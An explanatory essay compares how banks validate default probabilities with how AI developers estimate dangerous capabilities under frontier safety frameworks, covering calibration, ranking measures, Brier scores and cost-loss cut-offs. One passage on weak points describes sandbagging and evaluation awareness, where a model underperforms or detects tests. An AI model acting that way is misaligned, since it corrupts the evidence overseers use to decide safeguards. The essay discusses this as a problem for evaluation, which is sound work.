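# Ranking quality versus calibrated probabilities in estimates of dangerous AI capability

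## What banks and AI developers are trying to estimate

Risk estimates can be judged on their ranking quality and their calibration. Ranking quality, which bankers also call discriminatory power, is how well a set of scores ranks the cases that turn out badly as riskier than those that do not. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% probability will happen. Banks have had to show both properties in their estimates of loan default since the mid-2000s. Companies that build advanced AI now make comparable estimates. They judge whether a model has, or soon will have, abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and they add safeguards accordingly.

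Suppose a developer tests two models and reports that model B is riskier than model A. That ranking is enough to choose which model to examine first. But the ranking would be the same if both models were harmless, if both were dangerous, or if only B were risky enough to need safeguards. To decide whether B needs costly safeguards, or can be sold at all, someone has to estimate roughly how risky it is, and other people will want to know whether to believe that estimate.

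### Order and size

A bank lent to 100 bakeries and 100 restaurants. Over the next year, 2 bakeries and 10 restaurants failed to repay. Three analysts had estimated each firm's chance of default beforehand. Ines gave each bakery 2% and each restaurant 10%. Marek gave them 20% and 50%. Ruth gave every firm 6%.

Ines got both the order and the numbers right. Marek ranked the firms in the same order, so he scores the same as Ines on any measure of ranking quality, because such measures ignore the size of the estimates. But his figures would have led the bank to expect 70 defaults instead of 12. Ruth's 6% was well calibrated, since 12 of the 200 firms defaulted, but it doesn't help a loan officer choose between a bakery and a restaurant.

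Marek's error is easier to fix than Ruth's. After counting a year's defaults, the bank can replace his 20% with 2% and his 50% with 10% while keeping his ranking. To fix Ruth's error, she would have to learn something new about the firms. An AI developer can't correct its estimates of catastrophic risk the way the bank corrects Marek's, because it has no catastrophes to count.

### From a rating to a capital requirement

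A bank with thousands of borrowers scores each one on factors such as accounts, income and payment record. It groups similar scores into grades and gives each grade a probability of default (PD), its estimate of the chance that a borrower in that grade will default within a set period, usually a year. The bank can base the PD on its own record of past defaults, a statistical model, or the default rates of an outside agency's grades. Default has a fairly firm definition. Under the Basel rules, the international standards for bank capital, a borrower is in default when it is more than 90 days late with a material payment or when the bank judges it unlikely to pay in full.

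Capital is the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Take a home loan of $200,000 on which the bank expects to lose a quarter of the balance if the borrower defaults. With a PD of 1%, the average loss is 0.01 × 0.25 × $200,000, or $500 a year, and the bank can cover that from the interest. Capital is for years much worse than the average. The Basel formula converts the PD into the default rate of a year so bad that it should come about once in a thousand:

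bad-year default rate = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(PD) + √ρ × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − ρ)]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ, which the rules fix at 0.15 for home loans, measures how closely borrowers' finances move together. The bank must hold capital equal to the bad-year rate minus the PD, multiplied by the share of the loan it would lose in a default. With a PD of 1%, the bad-year rate is about 11%, so the capital is 0.25 × (11% − 1%) = 2.5% of the loan, or about $5,000. With a PD of 2%, the bad-year rate is 17.6% and the capital is about $7,800.

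Since the revised Basel framework of June 2004, banks with their supervisor's approval have been able to use their own PDs in this calculation. The Basel Committee's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005), a collection of research by supervisors from eleven countries, grew out of concern about that permission. A bank that halved every PD on its books would leave its borrowers in the same order, so a test of ranking would not detect the change. But the bank would hold over a third less capital against a home loan whose PD fell from 2% to 1%. A bank that gets the average PD right but ranks its borrowers badly holds too little capital against its worst loans and too much against its best, and it keeps lending to the wrong people.

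The Basel Committee's researchers therefore split the validation of default probabilities into two stages, one for discriminatory power and one for calibration. They found the methods for calibration much less advanced. Defaults are rare and tend to cluster, so a bank with well-calibrated estimates can fail a simple test in a bad year, while a test that allows for clustering detects only large errors. They concluded that statistical tests alone could not validate a rating system.

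### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists twelve companies with such a policy, nine of which use capability thresholds.

Three of those companies are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, in force since 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, dated 17 April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2. OpenAI plans to change it and promises, in an August statement titled *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a framework that brings together safeguards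 across training and deployment.

A developer begins with a threat model, which describes a plausible way the AI system could lead to a catastrophe. In the biological case, a person who wants to cause mass death but lacks the skill gets help from the model that would otherwise have to come from a trained biologist. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if it can identify such a threat model and measure the capability. The harm must also be severe, impossible to cause in the same way with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

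The developer derives a capability threshold from the threat model. The threshold describes the level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards, and its wording differs considerably between companies. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats.

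One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company counts it as met if its models could replace its whole research and engineering staff at competitive cost. It also counts it as met if it sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities improving at twice the earlier rate, provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and the trend points to still faster progress. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if the effective scale of training used to grow ninefold a year, it would now have to grow about 81-fold a year.

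Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025), which METR quotes, set a level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it by giving actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional "expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the probability of harm multiplied by its size, so Google DeepMind's wording already includes an estimate of risk, while OpenAI's describes only what a person could do with the model.

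To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, the developer runs evaluations. OpenAI uses automated tests, for instance on troubleshooting laboratory work, and decides beforehand what score will count as a sign of a possible crossing. Human experts check the automated results with slower studies, including laboratory trials. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews all the evidence and recommends what to do, and the company's leadership decides. An evaluation score is like a credit score that nobody has yet matched to a probability of default. A higher score suggests a more capable model, but the scale has no natural unit of danger. Banks convert scores to probabilities by counting defaults, whereas OpenAI's committee uses what the company calls "holistic judgment" to judge whether a model has reached a threshold.

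Safeguards for a model over the threshold include training it to refuse dangerous requests, watching for misuse, vetting users and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft. OpenAI requires them before release for models at its High level, and also during development for models at its Critical level, which covers qualitatively new threats. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from more ambitious ones it recommends to the whole industry. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months explaining its reasoning about overall risk.

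A developer may leave a safety buffer between the capability level that triggers action and the level it considers dangerous, because a model can cross a threshold between rounds of testing and testers can fail to elicit everything it can do. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" meant to warn that a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and it may test more often or move the alert if progress is too fast for the buffer. Anthropic started with a fixed sixfold buffer but dropped it in October 2024 because it judged the science of evaluations too immature to support a precise figure. To decide how wide a buffer should be, a developer has to estimate how far apart capability levels are, which even a perfect ranking of models doesn't show.

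A risk threshold instead limits the probability of harm of a given severity. For illustration, a developer might commit not to exceed a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an event that kills a thousand people. The three companies describe tolerable risk in words rather than numbers. Anthropic writes of keeping catastrophic risks "reliably low", OpenAI of safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Google DeepMind of bringing it to "an acceptable level". The passages that METR reproduces suggest that regulators have not pressed for numbers either. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires risk tiers defined in terms of capabilities and makes risk estimates optional, while California's Senate Bill 53 refers to thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

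### Three quantities behind the word "risky"

People who call a model risky may mean what it can do now, how soon a later model will cross a threshold, or how likely serious harm is. A bank predicts whether a borrower will default, but the outcome to predict for an AI model depends on which of these they mean.

For present capability, the counterpart of default is a demonstration that the model can do the dangerous task at the level the threshold describes. Testers can sometimes produce one on the spot. Failing to produce one proves less. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to get results from it. A developer could therefore say "we put the chance that this model is over the threshold at 20%" and eventually learn the answer, but developers tend to use vaguer language. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that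 it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*, it had concluded that the model met the threshold. "Cannot rule out" is compatible with a probability of 5% or 60%, so nobody can check such statements for calibration.

A capability forecast predicts when, or at what scale of training, a model will reach a threshold. The equivalent of a default is the model crossing that threshold by the forecast date or scale. Anyone can observe this later if the threshold is clearly defined, but Anthropic concedes that its threshold for automated research "has proven difficult to operationalize". The words "observe or expect" also allow the company to declare a crossing based on a forecast, as it did in November 2026. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors it had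 met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, one day after stating that its newest model had not met it. Both statements can be true, since one is about a trend and the other about a single model. But a forecaster who had given a 30% chance of a crossing by the end of the year would not know how to score her forecast. Banks have a milder version of this problem with the clause about borrowers who are "unlikely to pay", but the 90-day rule usually resolves these cases before long.

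For the probability of serious harm, the counterpart of default is a catastrophe. No AI-enabled catastrophe on the scale that OpenAI describes has occurred, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of its safeguards are against harms "that have never been realized". The probability of harm also depends on more than the model's capability. A capable model does damage only if someone tries to use it for harm (or the model acts dangerously on its own), the safeguards fail and the rest of the plan works. To use invented figures, suppose there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability, a 10% chance of an attempt in a given year, a 2% chance that the safeguards fail and a 10% chance that the attempt then succeeds. Multiplied together, these give a probability of one in 10,000. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) includes judgements of both risk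 and capability. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

### Where the comparison with banks is weak

A bank with 10,000 loans at a PD of 1% has about 100 defaults a year. OpenAI tracks three categories of capability with two thresholds in each, so its framework can only ever produce six first crossings. Those six would not be independent, because a new training method can raise several abilities at once, and at several companies, much as a recession pushes many borrowers into default together. Statisticians call this kind of cause a common shock. The Basel Committee's researchers thought five years of loan data was too little for a strong test, and a handful of linked crossings will support a much weaker test than that.

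Rapid change makes dangerous AI capability even harder to estimate. This year's borrowers in a given grade are usually a fair guide to next year's, but a new AI model may owe its abilities to methods that did not exist when its predecessor was tested. The definitions also change. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and three of them changed how it defines or applies a capability threshold. The changes were made for sensible reasons, but a bank that redefined default three times in five months would have no usable default rate.

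Safeguards also make it harder to tell whether an estimate was right. If an AI developer expects harm and takes steps to prevent it, and no harm follows, the steps may have worked or the estimate may have been too high. Banks do not have this problem when they hold more capital against a loan, because the capital has no effect on whether the borrower repays.

A firm can make its accounts look better to a loan officer, but the bank will still see when it misses payments. If an AI model performs worse in tests than in ordinary use, which researchers call sandbagging, both the estimate and the evidence that would normally expose the error are wrong. Anthropic expects that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, is more common than the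 company believes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate section on the subject in its assessment of weapons risk. Where testers cannot overcome sandbagging, OpenAI proposes assuming a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored. This is a reasonable precaution, but it deliberately gives up calibration, because estimates that lean towards danger will, if they work as intended, be too high more often than too low.

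## Which decisions need a ranking and which need a probability

How much an inaccurate estimate matters depends on the decision someone bases on it. Weather forecasters have a simple model of such decisions. A town that expects frost can salt its roads or leave them alone. Salting costs an amount C whether or not the roads freeze. If the town does nothing and they freeze, accidents and delays cost it a larger amount, L. With p as the probability of a freeze, the expected cost is C with salt and p × L without it. Salting is therefore cheaper on average when

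p × L > C, which is the same as p > C/L.

If salting the roads costs a town $5,000 and a freeze on unsalted roads costs it $100,000, the town should salt whenever the chance of a freeze is above 5%. *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European weather centre ECMWF, uses this cost-loss model to explain how to turn probability forecasts into yes-or-no decisions. For an AI developer, the cost is the price of a safeguard, and the loss is the damage from a catastrophe that the safeguard would prevent.

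Most safeguards prevent only part of the loss. One that removes a share e of the risk prevents an average loss of e × p × L, so the cut-off rises to C/(e × L). *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives a medical example. A drug lowers a patient's risk of a heart attack by a tenth, but 1% of the people who take it suffer an equally harmful side effect. The drug is worth taking only if the patient's risk is above 10%. If it lowered the risk by a fifth, the cut-off would be 5%.

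The rule minimises the average cost over many decisions. A town has many frosty nights and can recover from a bad one, but a developer may not get a second chance after a catastrophe. Outcomes can vary widely around the average, and Stephenson (2025) derives both the mean and the variance of the total loss for people who act repeatedly on warnings of a severe event. A cautious developer can allow for this by setting L higher than the sum of a catastrophe's damages, which lowers the cut-off.

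### Three models and one cut-off

Suppose a developer has three models, Alder, Birch and Cedar. Without safeguards, their true chances of causing a catastrophe this year are 0.02%, 0.2% and 2%. The catastrophe would cost $10 billion, and the developer can buy safeguards that prevent it for $10 million per model. C/L is then 0.1%, so only Birch and Cedar should get safeguards. The table compares the decisions that follow from three sets of estimates. The last column adds the price of the safeguards to the expected losses from the models without them.

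| Estimates | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Models given safeguards | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | Birch, Cedar | $22 million |
| 30 times too low | 0.0007% | 0.007% | 0.07% | None | $222 million |
| The average for all three | 0.74% | 0.74% | 0.74% | All three | $30 million |

Like Marek's loan estimates, the estimates in the second row are in perfect order but are the wrong size. The AUC, a common measure of ranking quality, is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case has a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Dividing all the scores by 30 doesn't change which score in a pair is higher, so the AUC stays the same. The same is true of any other change that keeps the scores in order, such as squaring them or taking logarithms. But such a change can move a score from one side of C/L to the other. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a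 test for prostate cancer. Dividing all its predictions by ten would not change the AUC, but a man with a 40% risk would hear that it was 4% and would probably decline a biopsy.

The estimates in the third row are right on average, and using them costs only $8 million more than using the correct ones, all of it from restricting Alder needlessly. The extra cost is this small only because safeguards are cheap. If they cost $100 million per model, the cut-off would be 1%, and a developer who believed that every model had a risk of 0.74% would protect none of them, including Cedar, whose expected loss is $200 million.

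### Sorting the decisions

A ranking is enough to choose which model to test first. A team with time to examine one model this week should test Cedar, and it would make the same choice if all the estimates were 30 times too low. If it has the budget for two equally expensive rounds of testing, it should test Cedar and Birch.

When some tests take longer than others, the team also needs to know the ratios between the risks. If testing Cedar takes as long as testing twelve models like Birch, it matters whether Cedar is five times as risky as Birch or fifty times. Blöchlinger's *Validation of Default Probabilities* separates calibration into two parts. Estimates have the right "shape" if the ratios between them are right, and the right "level" if their average is right. In one of his examples, a bank gives two groups of borrowers default probabilities of 1% and 2% when the true figures are 2%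 and 4%. The shape is correct, but the level is half what it should be. If only the shape is right, a team can divide a fixed amount of testing time sensibly, but it can't work out how much time to set aside.

A developer can also use a ranking to apply an earlier judgement to a new model. Suppose it has already decided that Alder is acceptable without safeguards. If a new model is less risky than Alder and just as useful, it is acceptable too, and the developer doesn't need a numerical estimate of either model's risk. Arguments about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already available, often have this form. They depend on the earlier judgement being sound, and they don't work for a model that ranks between Alder and Birch, because its risk could be above or below the cut-off.

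Other decisions depend on the actual size of the risk, such as whether a model meets an absolute release limit, like a maximum probability of catastrophe per year, and whether its benefits justify its risk. Releasing Birch without safeguards carries an expected loss of $20 million, which is worth accepting for a benefit of $30 million but not for one of $15 million. Ranking the models by benefit as well as risk would not settle the second question, since the same model could rank first on both.

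Adding up risks also requires probabilities. If a regulator limited the total risk from all of a company's models to 0.5% a year, ten models like Alder would use about 0.2%, while Cedar alone would exceed the limit. Expected losses add up this way even if a common shock links the models.

A yes-or-no decision with a single cut-off doesn't need fully calibrated estimates, because each estimate only has to be on the correct side. The developer still makes the right decisions if the estimates for Alder, Birch and Cedar are all wrong by the same factor, as long as each estimate is more than half and less than five times the true value. Cedar's estimate alone could be almost 20 times too low without changing the decision. The order can also be wrong, since Birch and Cedar would both still get safeguards if their estimates were swapped. A developer trying to improve its estimates should therefore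 concentrate on models near the cut-off.

Errors near a cut-off can change many decisions. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two British models of ten-year cardiovascular disease risk, using the records of two million patients. The two ranked patients almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. With the usual cut-off of 20%, doctors would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment if they used QRISK2, and 206 if they used NICE Framingham, even though it ranked patients slightly better. Doctors using NICE Framingham could raise the cut-off, but to know how far, they would have to compare its scores with observed rates of disease, which means calibrating them.

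### One score for order and size

Forecasters often want a single number for the quality of their probabilities. The most common is the Brier score, which Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so the best possible score is 0.

Ines, the analyst who gave each bakery a 2% chance of default and each restaurant 10%, scores (0.02 − 1)² = 0.9604 for a bakery that defaulted and (0.02 − 0)² = 0.0004 for one that repaid. Over all 200 firms her average is 0.0548. In 1973 Murphy showed how to split such a score into three parts:

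Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

When cases are grouped by the forecast they received, the reliability term is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and its observed frequency, weighted by the number of cases in each group. Despite the name, a high value is bad, and perfectly calibrated forecasts have a value of zero. The resolution term is the same weighted average, but of the squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall frequency. It is high when the forecaster has separated cases with very different outcomes. Uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus itself, and it does not depend on the forecasts. With 12 defaults among 200 firms, it is 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564.

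| Analyst | Forecasts (bakery, restaurant) | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 2%, 10% | 0 | 0.0016 | 0.0564 | 0.0548 |
| Marek | 20%, 50% | 0.0962 | 0.0016 | 0.0564 | 0.1510 |
| Ruth | 6%, 6% | 0 | 0 | 0.0564 | 0.0564 |

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a short way to reach the same figures. Replacing each of Marek's forecasts with the frequency observed in its group gives Ines's forecasts. This lowers the score from 0.1510 to 0.0548, and the difference is Marek's reliability term. The resolution is the difference in score between those corrected forecasts and a simple reference forecast, here Ruth's 6% for everyone. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends Murphy's result to every strictly proper score.

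Resolution is close to ranking quality but not identical. An analyst who got the firms backwards, giving bakeries 10% and restaurants 2%, would have the same resolution as Ines, because the two groups would be just as well separated. The mistake would appear in the reliability term.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if any other answer gives a worse one. If the true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected Brier score is

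q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when p equals q. The average absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper score, because for an event with a 10% probability, a forecast of 0% gets the best expected score. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) points out that the AUC need not be proper either.

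A proper scoring rule can still be unsuitable for rare dangers. The Brier score penalises a forecast for its distance from the truth, regardless of direction. Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, considers an event with a 10% probability. A forecast of 0% has an expected score of 0.1, and a forecast of 25% scores slightly worse, at 0.1125, though someone who acts when the probability exceeds 5% would be better off with the 25% forecast. The logarithmic score, which is also proper, reverses that order. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the penalty for calling an event impossible is infinite if it occurs.

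The Brier score reflects both calibration and discriminatory power. The Basel Committee's researchers wrote that it "is not a measure of calibration accuracy" and classed it as a measure of discriminatory power, reasoning that it compares forecasts with outcomes and not with true default probabilities, which nobody can observe. They were right that a low score does not demonstrate good calibration, and Hoessly lists the belief that it does among the common misconceptions. But their label is wrong, because Ines and Marek rank the firms identically and the entire difference between their scores comes from calibration. The score depends on resolution alone only among forecasters who are already calibrated, such as Ines and Ruth. Anyone using the score to check calibration should look at its reliability term separately.

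The researchers' other complaint, which matters more for catastrophes, is that even an uninformative forecast scores close to zero when events are rare. If one borrower in 1,000 defaults, an analyst who gives everyone a 0.1% chance of default scores 0.000999, and one who declares default impossible scores 0.001. Even in the bakery example, where defaults are much more common, Ines's score beats Ruth's by less than 3%. The researchers recommend comparing each score with that of the uninformative forecast.

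### Net benefit

Doctors face the same problem when they choose a risk model, and medical statisticians have tried to build the consequences of decisions into the measure itself. Vickers and Elkin introduced the best-known method in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They begin with the threshold probability, the risk at which a patient would choose treatment. A man who would accept a biopsy at a 10% risk of serious prostate cancer, but not below, is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The net benefit of a model at threshold t is

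net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × t/(1 − t)

where n is the number of patients, a true positive is a patient with the disease whom the model flags for treatment, and a false positive is one without the disease whom it flags.

The formula follows from the cost-loss rule. Protecting against an event that would have happened saves L − C, and protecting against one that would not have happened wastes C. Each false alarm therefore cancels C/(L − C) of the saving from a correct alarm, which equals t/(1 − t) when t = C/L.

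*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) compared net benefit with the Brier score for a disease that affects 20% of patients. The paper shifted the predictions of a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.75 up or down without changing their order. It used a threshold of 5%, which suits a disease that is deadly if missed and easy to treat.

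| Predictions | AUC | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at 5% (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 0.75 | 0.1386 | 0.1595 |
| Too high | 0.75 | 0.1708 | 0.1583 |
| Too low | 0.75 | 0.1540 | 0.1483 |
| Much too low | 0.75 | 0.1760 | 0.0921 |
| No model, treat everyone | 0.5 | 0.8000 | 0.1579 |

Doctors who used either of the models with low predictions would do worse than doctors who ignored the models and treated everybody. Yet the model whose predictions are too low gets a better Brier score than the one whose predictions are too high. If a developer's safeguards are a small burden compared with a catastrophe, the medical example supports the practice of erring towards higher estimates of danger when the evidence is unclear, but only for decisions with a low cut-off. Somebody adding up risks or weighing them against benefits would still want estimates that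 hadn't been shifted upwards.

A model can also rank cases better than chance, be well calibrated, and still not be worth using. Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, describe two models that predict the result of a prostate biopsy. One had an AUC of 0.67 and some miscalibration, and the other had an AUC of 0.61. Neither gave a higher net benefit than a biopsy for every man with a raised blood marker, unless the risk threshold for a biopsy was above 30%, and few men would wait for a risk that high.

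Medical researchers have not settled on one measure of how well a predictive model performs. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 measures and recommends reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the outcome. But studies of machine learning models in medicine leave out calibration more often than any other measure, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores for heart surgery.

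### Whether to state a number at all

An AI developer could refuse to publish probabilities of catastrophe on the grounds that nobody knows them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, comes close to this position. It accepts that a limit on risk has the most direct link to harm. Aviation regulators can set a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data and understand how aircraft fail. Advanced AI has little history and may fail in new ways. The Forum therefore favours capability thresholds as a compromise that developers can use while risk estimates remain uncertain.

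Reporting a number can also mislead readers. Suppose a committee believes that Birch's risk is between 0.01% and 1% and reports 0.09%. The figure is just under the cut-off, and readers may take it for a measurement like the failure rate of an aircraft. The committee could more easily defend saying that Birch is riskier than Alder and less risky than Cedar. It may also make sense to work on the order first. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, note that forecasters can in principle always correct reliability statistically but can't improve resolution that way. But as with Marek's estimates, the correction requires a record of outcomes, which a developer may eventually have for forecasts of capability, though not for catastrophes.

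A developer's decision about safeguards implies a probability even if the developer doesn't state one. If $10 million of safeguards would prevent a $10 billion loss, a developer that releases Birch without them is acting as if the risk were below 0.1%, while buying them implies a higher risk. This inference is rough, because the cost and the loss are uncertain and a company may also buy safeguards to satisfy the law or protect its reputation. But if the developer writes down the probability, the cost and the loss, a critic can say which one is wrong. Governments, customers and insurers can also apply their own cut-offs, which they can't do if they have only the developer's verdict.

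Uncertainty about the number is not a reason to put off the choice either. Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues imagine a statistician who has to catch a train and can take either of two buses. In past data, one bus reached the station in time on 70% of trips and the other on 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The statistician should still take the first bus, because waiting for better data means missing the train. A developer with a release date is in a similar position, although it can sometimes move the date.

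A range is often enough to decide whether a model needs safeguards. If everyone agrees that Cedar's risk is between 0.5% and 5%, it needs them, because the whole range is above the 0.1% cut-off. When the range crosses the cut-off, the developer should use the average of the possible values, because the expected loss depends on it. Suppose the developer thinks Birch's risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. The middle value is exactly at the cut-off, but the average is 0.37%, nearly four times as high, so the developer should buy the safeguards. The width of the range matters separately, in deciding how much to spend on further testing before the next decision.

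## Measuring how well a ranking works

A bank can test a ranking of its borrowers by waiting a year and checking where the defaulters ranked. Suppose it ranks ten borrowers from riskiest to safest, and the first and fourth default while the other eight repay. The bank can draw two curves from this record, each of which gives a single figure for ranking quality.

The cumulative accuracy profile (CAP) shows how quickly the bank finds the defaulters as it works down the list. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how many good borrowers it would have to turn away to avoid the defaulters. The table gives the figures for both, assuming the bank rejects everyone down to a given place on the list.

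| Rejects the riskiest | Share of all borrowers | Share of defaulters caught | Share of repayers turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 30% | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 40% | 100% | 25% |
| 7 | 70% | 100% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

To draw the CAP, the bank plots the share of defaulters caught against the share of all borrowers. A random ranking would on average catch a tenth of the defaulters in the first tenth of the list, a fifth in the first fifth and so on, which gives a diagonal line with an area of 0.5 beneath it. The area under this bank's curve is 0.8. A perfect ranking would have had the two defaulters in first and second place, for an area of 0.9. The accuracy ratio divides the bank's improvement on chance by the largest improvement possible:

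accuracy ratio = (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.75

To draw the ROC curve, the bank plots the share of defaulters caught against the share of repayers turned away. The curve stays at 50% until the bank has turned away a quarter of the repayers, then jumps to 100%. The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.875.

Counting pairs gives the same figures without drawing curves. Pairing each of the two defaulters with each of the eight repayers makes 16 pairs. The defaulter in first place ranks above all eight repayers, and the one in fourth place ranks above six of them, so 14 pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 14/16 = 0.875. The accuracy ratio, which always equals 2 × AUC − 1, is the number of correct pairs minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total, or (14 − 2)/16 = 0.75.

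A tied pair counts as half. Ines gave every bakery 2% and every restaurant 10%, so nearly half of her pairs are ties, and her AUC is only 0.68 even though her estimates were exactly right.

### How many defaults the measure needs

With two defaulters among ten names, an AUC of 0.875 could be luck. The defaulters can be placed in 45 ways, and four of those ways give an AUC at least that high, so a random ordering would do as well about one time in eleven.

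The Basel Committee's researchers give a simple upper limit on the uncertainty. The variance of a measured AUC is at most A(1 − A)/N, where A is the true AUC and N is the number of defaulters or repayers, whichever is smaller. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either way. For a true AUC of 0.75, it can therefore be up to this wide:

| Defaults | Width of the 95% interval for the AUC | Width for the accuracy ratio |
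|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 1.07 |
| 50 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 500 | 0.076 | 0.15 |

With 10 defaults, an interval of the maximum width centred on 0.75 would run from 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, to 1.02, above the highest possible score of 1. That impossible value is a sign that the formula is becoming unreliable, and the researchers advise having around 50 defaults before using it. A bank needs four times as many defaults to halve the width, and adding thousands more borrowers who repay hardly helps. The formula also assumes that defaults are independent. If all ten defaulters were builders hit by the same property slump, the uncertainty would be greater than the table shows.

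A bank should also test its ranking on borrowers whose data it did not use to build the ranking. A scoring formula can fit chance patterns in the old data, and its AUC will then fall when the bank applies it to new customers.

### Why banks can't simply compare their ratios

The researchers found that accuracy ratios in practice tend to be between 50% and 80%, but they saw no meaningful way to set a general minimum. One reason is that the ratio depends on who the borrowers are. If Ines's bank had lent only to restaurants, she would have given every firm 10%, so every pair would have tied and her AUC would have been 0.5, even though she would have known just as much about restaurants.

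The AUC has an advantage here over the shape of the CAP, which changes with the proportion of defaulters. If one bank has twice the proportion of defaulters as another, their AUCs will still match as long as defaulters' scores are spread the same way at both banks and so are non-defaulters' scores. But banks with different customers rarely have the same spread of scores. A lender with both very safe and very risky customers has an easier ranking task than one whose customers are all moderately risky.

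Lingo and Winkler, in *Discriminatory power*, conclude from this that banks could drop the measure. They show that the AUC and accuracy ratio depend on the portfolio, vary by chance and contain information about calibration. In their view, a rating system with finely divided grades and good calibration already has all the discriminatory power it can attain, so a validator need only check those two properties. Tasche (2006), in *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates*, had made the similar point that if every grade has the right probability of default, the grades must also be in the right order.

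Ruth's 6% for every firm shows why calibration alone is not enough and why Lingo and Winkler add the condition about fine grades. Their argument is sound for a bank with plenty of defaults in each grade. With few defaults, fine grades make calibration harder to check because they divide the same defaults among more groups. The AUC can still give a rough measure of how well the bank ranks firms, because it pools all the pairs.

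AUC ignores the size of the scores, but it can still contain information about calibration, because a set of probabilities implies an AUC that can be compared with the observed one. If an analyst gives bakeries 5.9% and restaurants 6.1%, the implied AUC is 0.504, and an observed figure of 0.68 suggests that the two groups differ much more than the analyst thought. This is a weak check, though. Marek's estimates of 20% and 50% imply an AUC of 0.66, close to the observed 0.68, even though he predicted almost six times too many defaults.

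### Borrowing someone else's ranking

Some banks lend to large companies or governments that almost never default, so they have too few defaults to measure an AUC. If a rating agency such as Moody's has graded some of the same borrowers, a bank can build a shadow rating, a formula that reproduces the agency's grades from information such as company accounts. The bank applies the formula to borrowers that the agency has not graded and takes their default probabilities from the agency's records.

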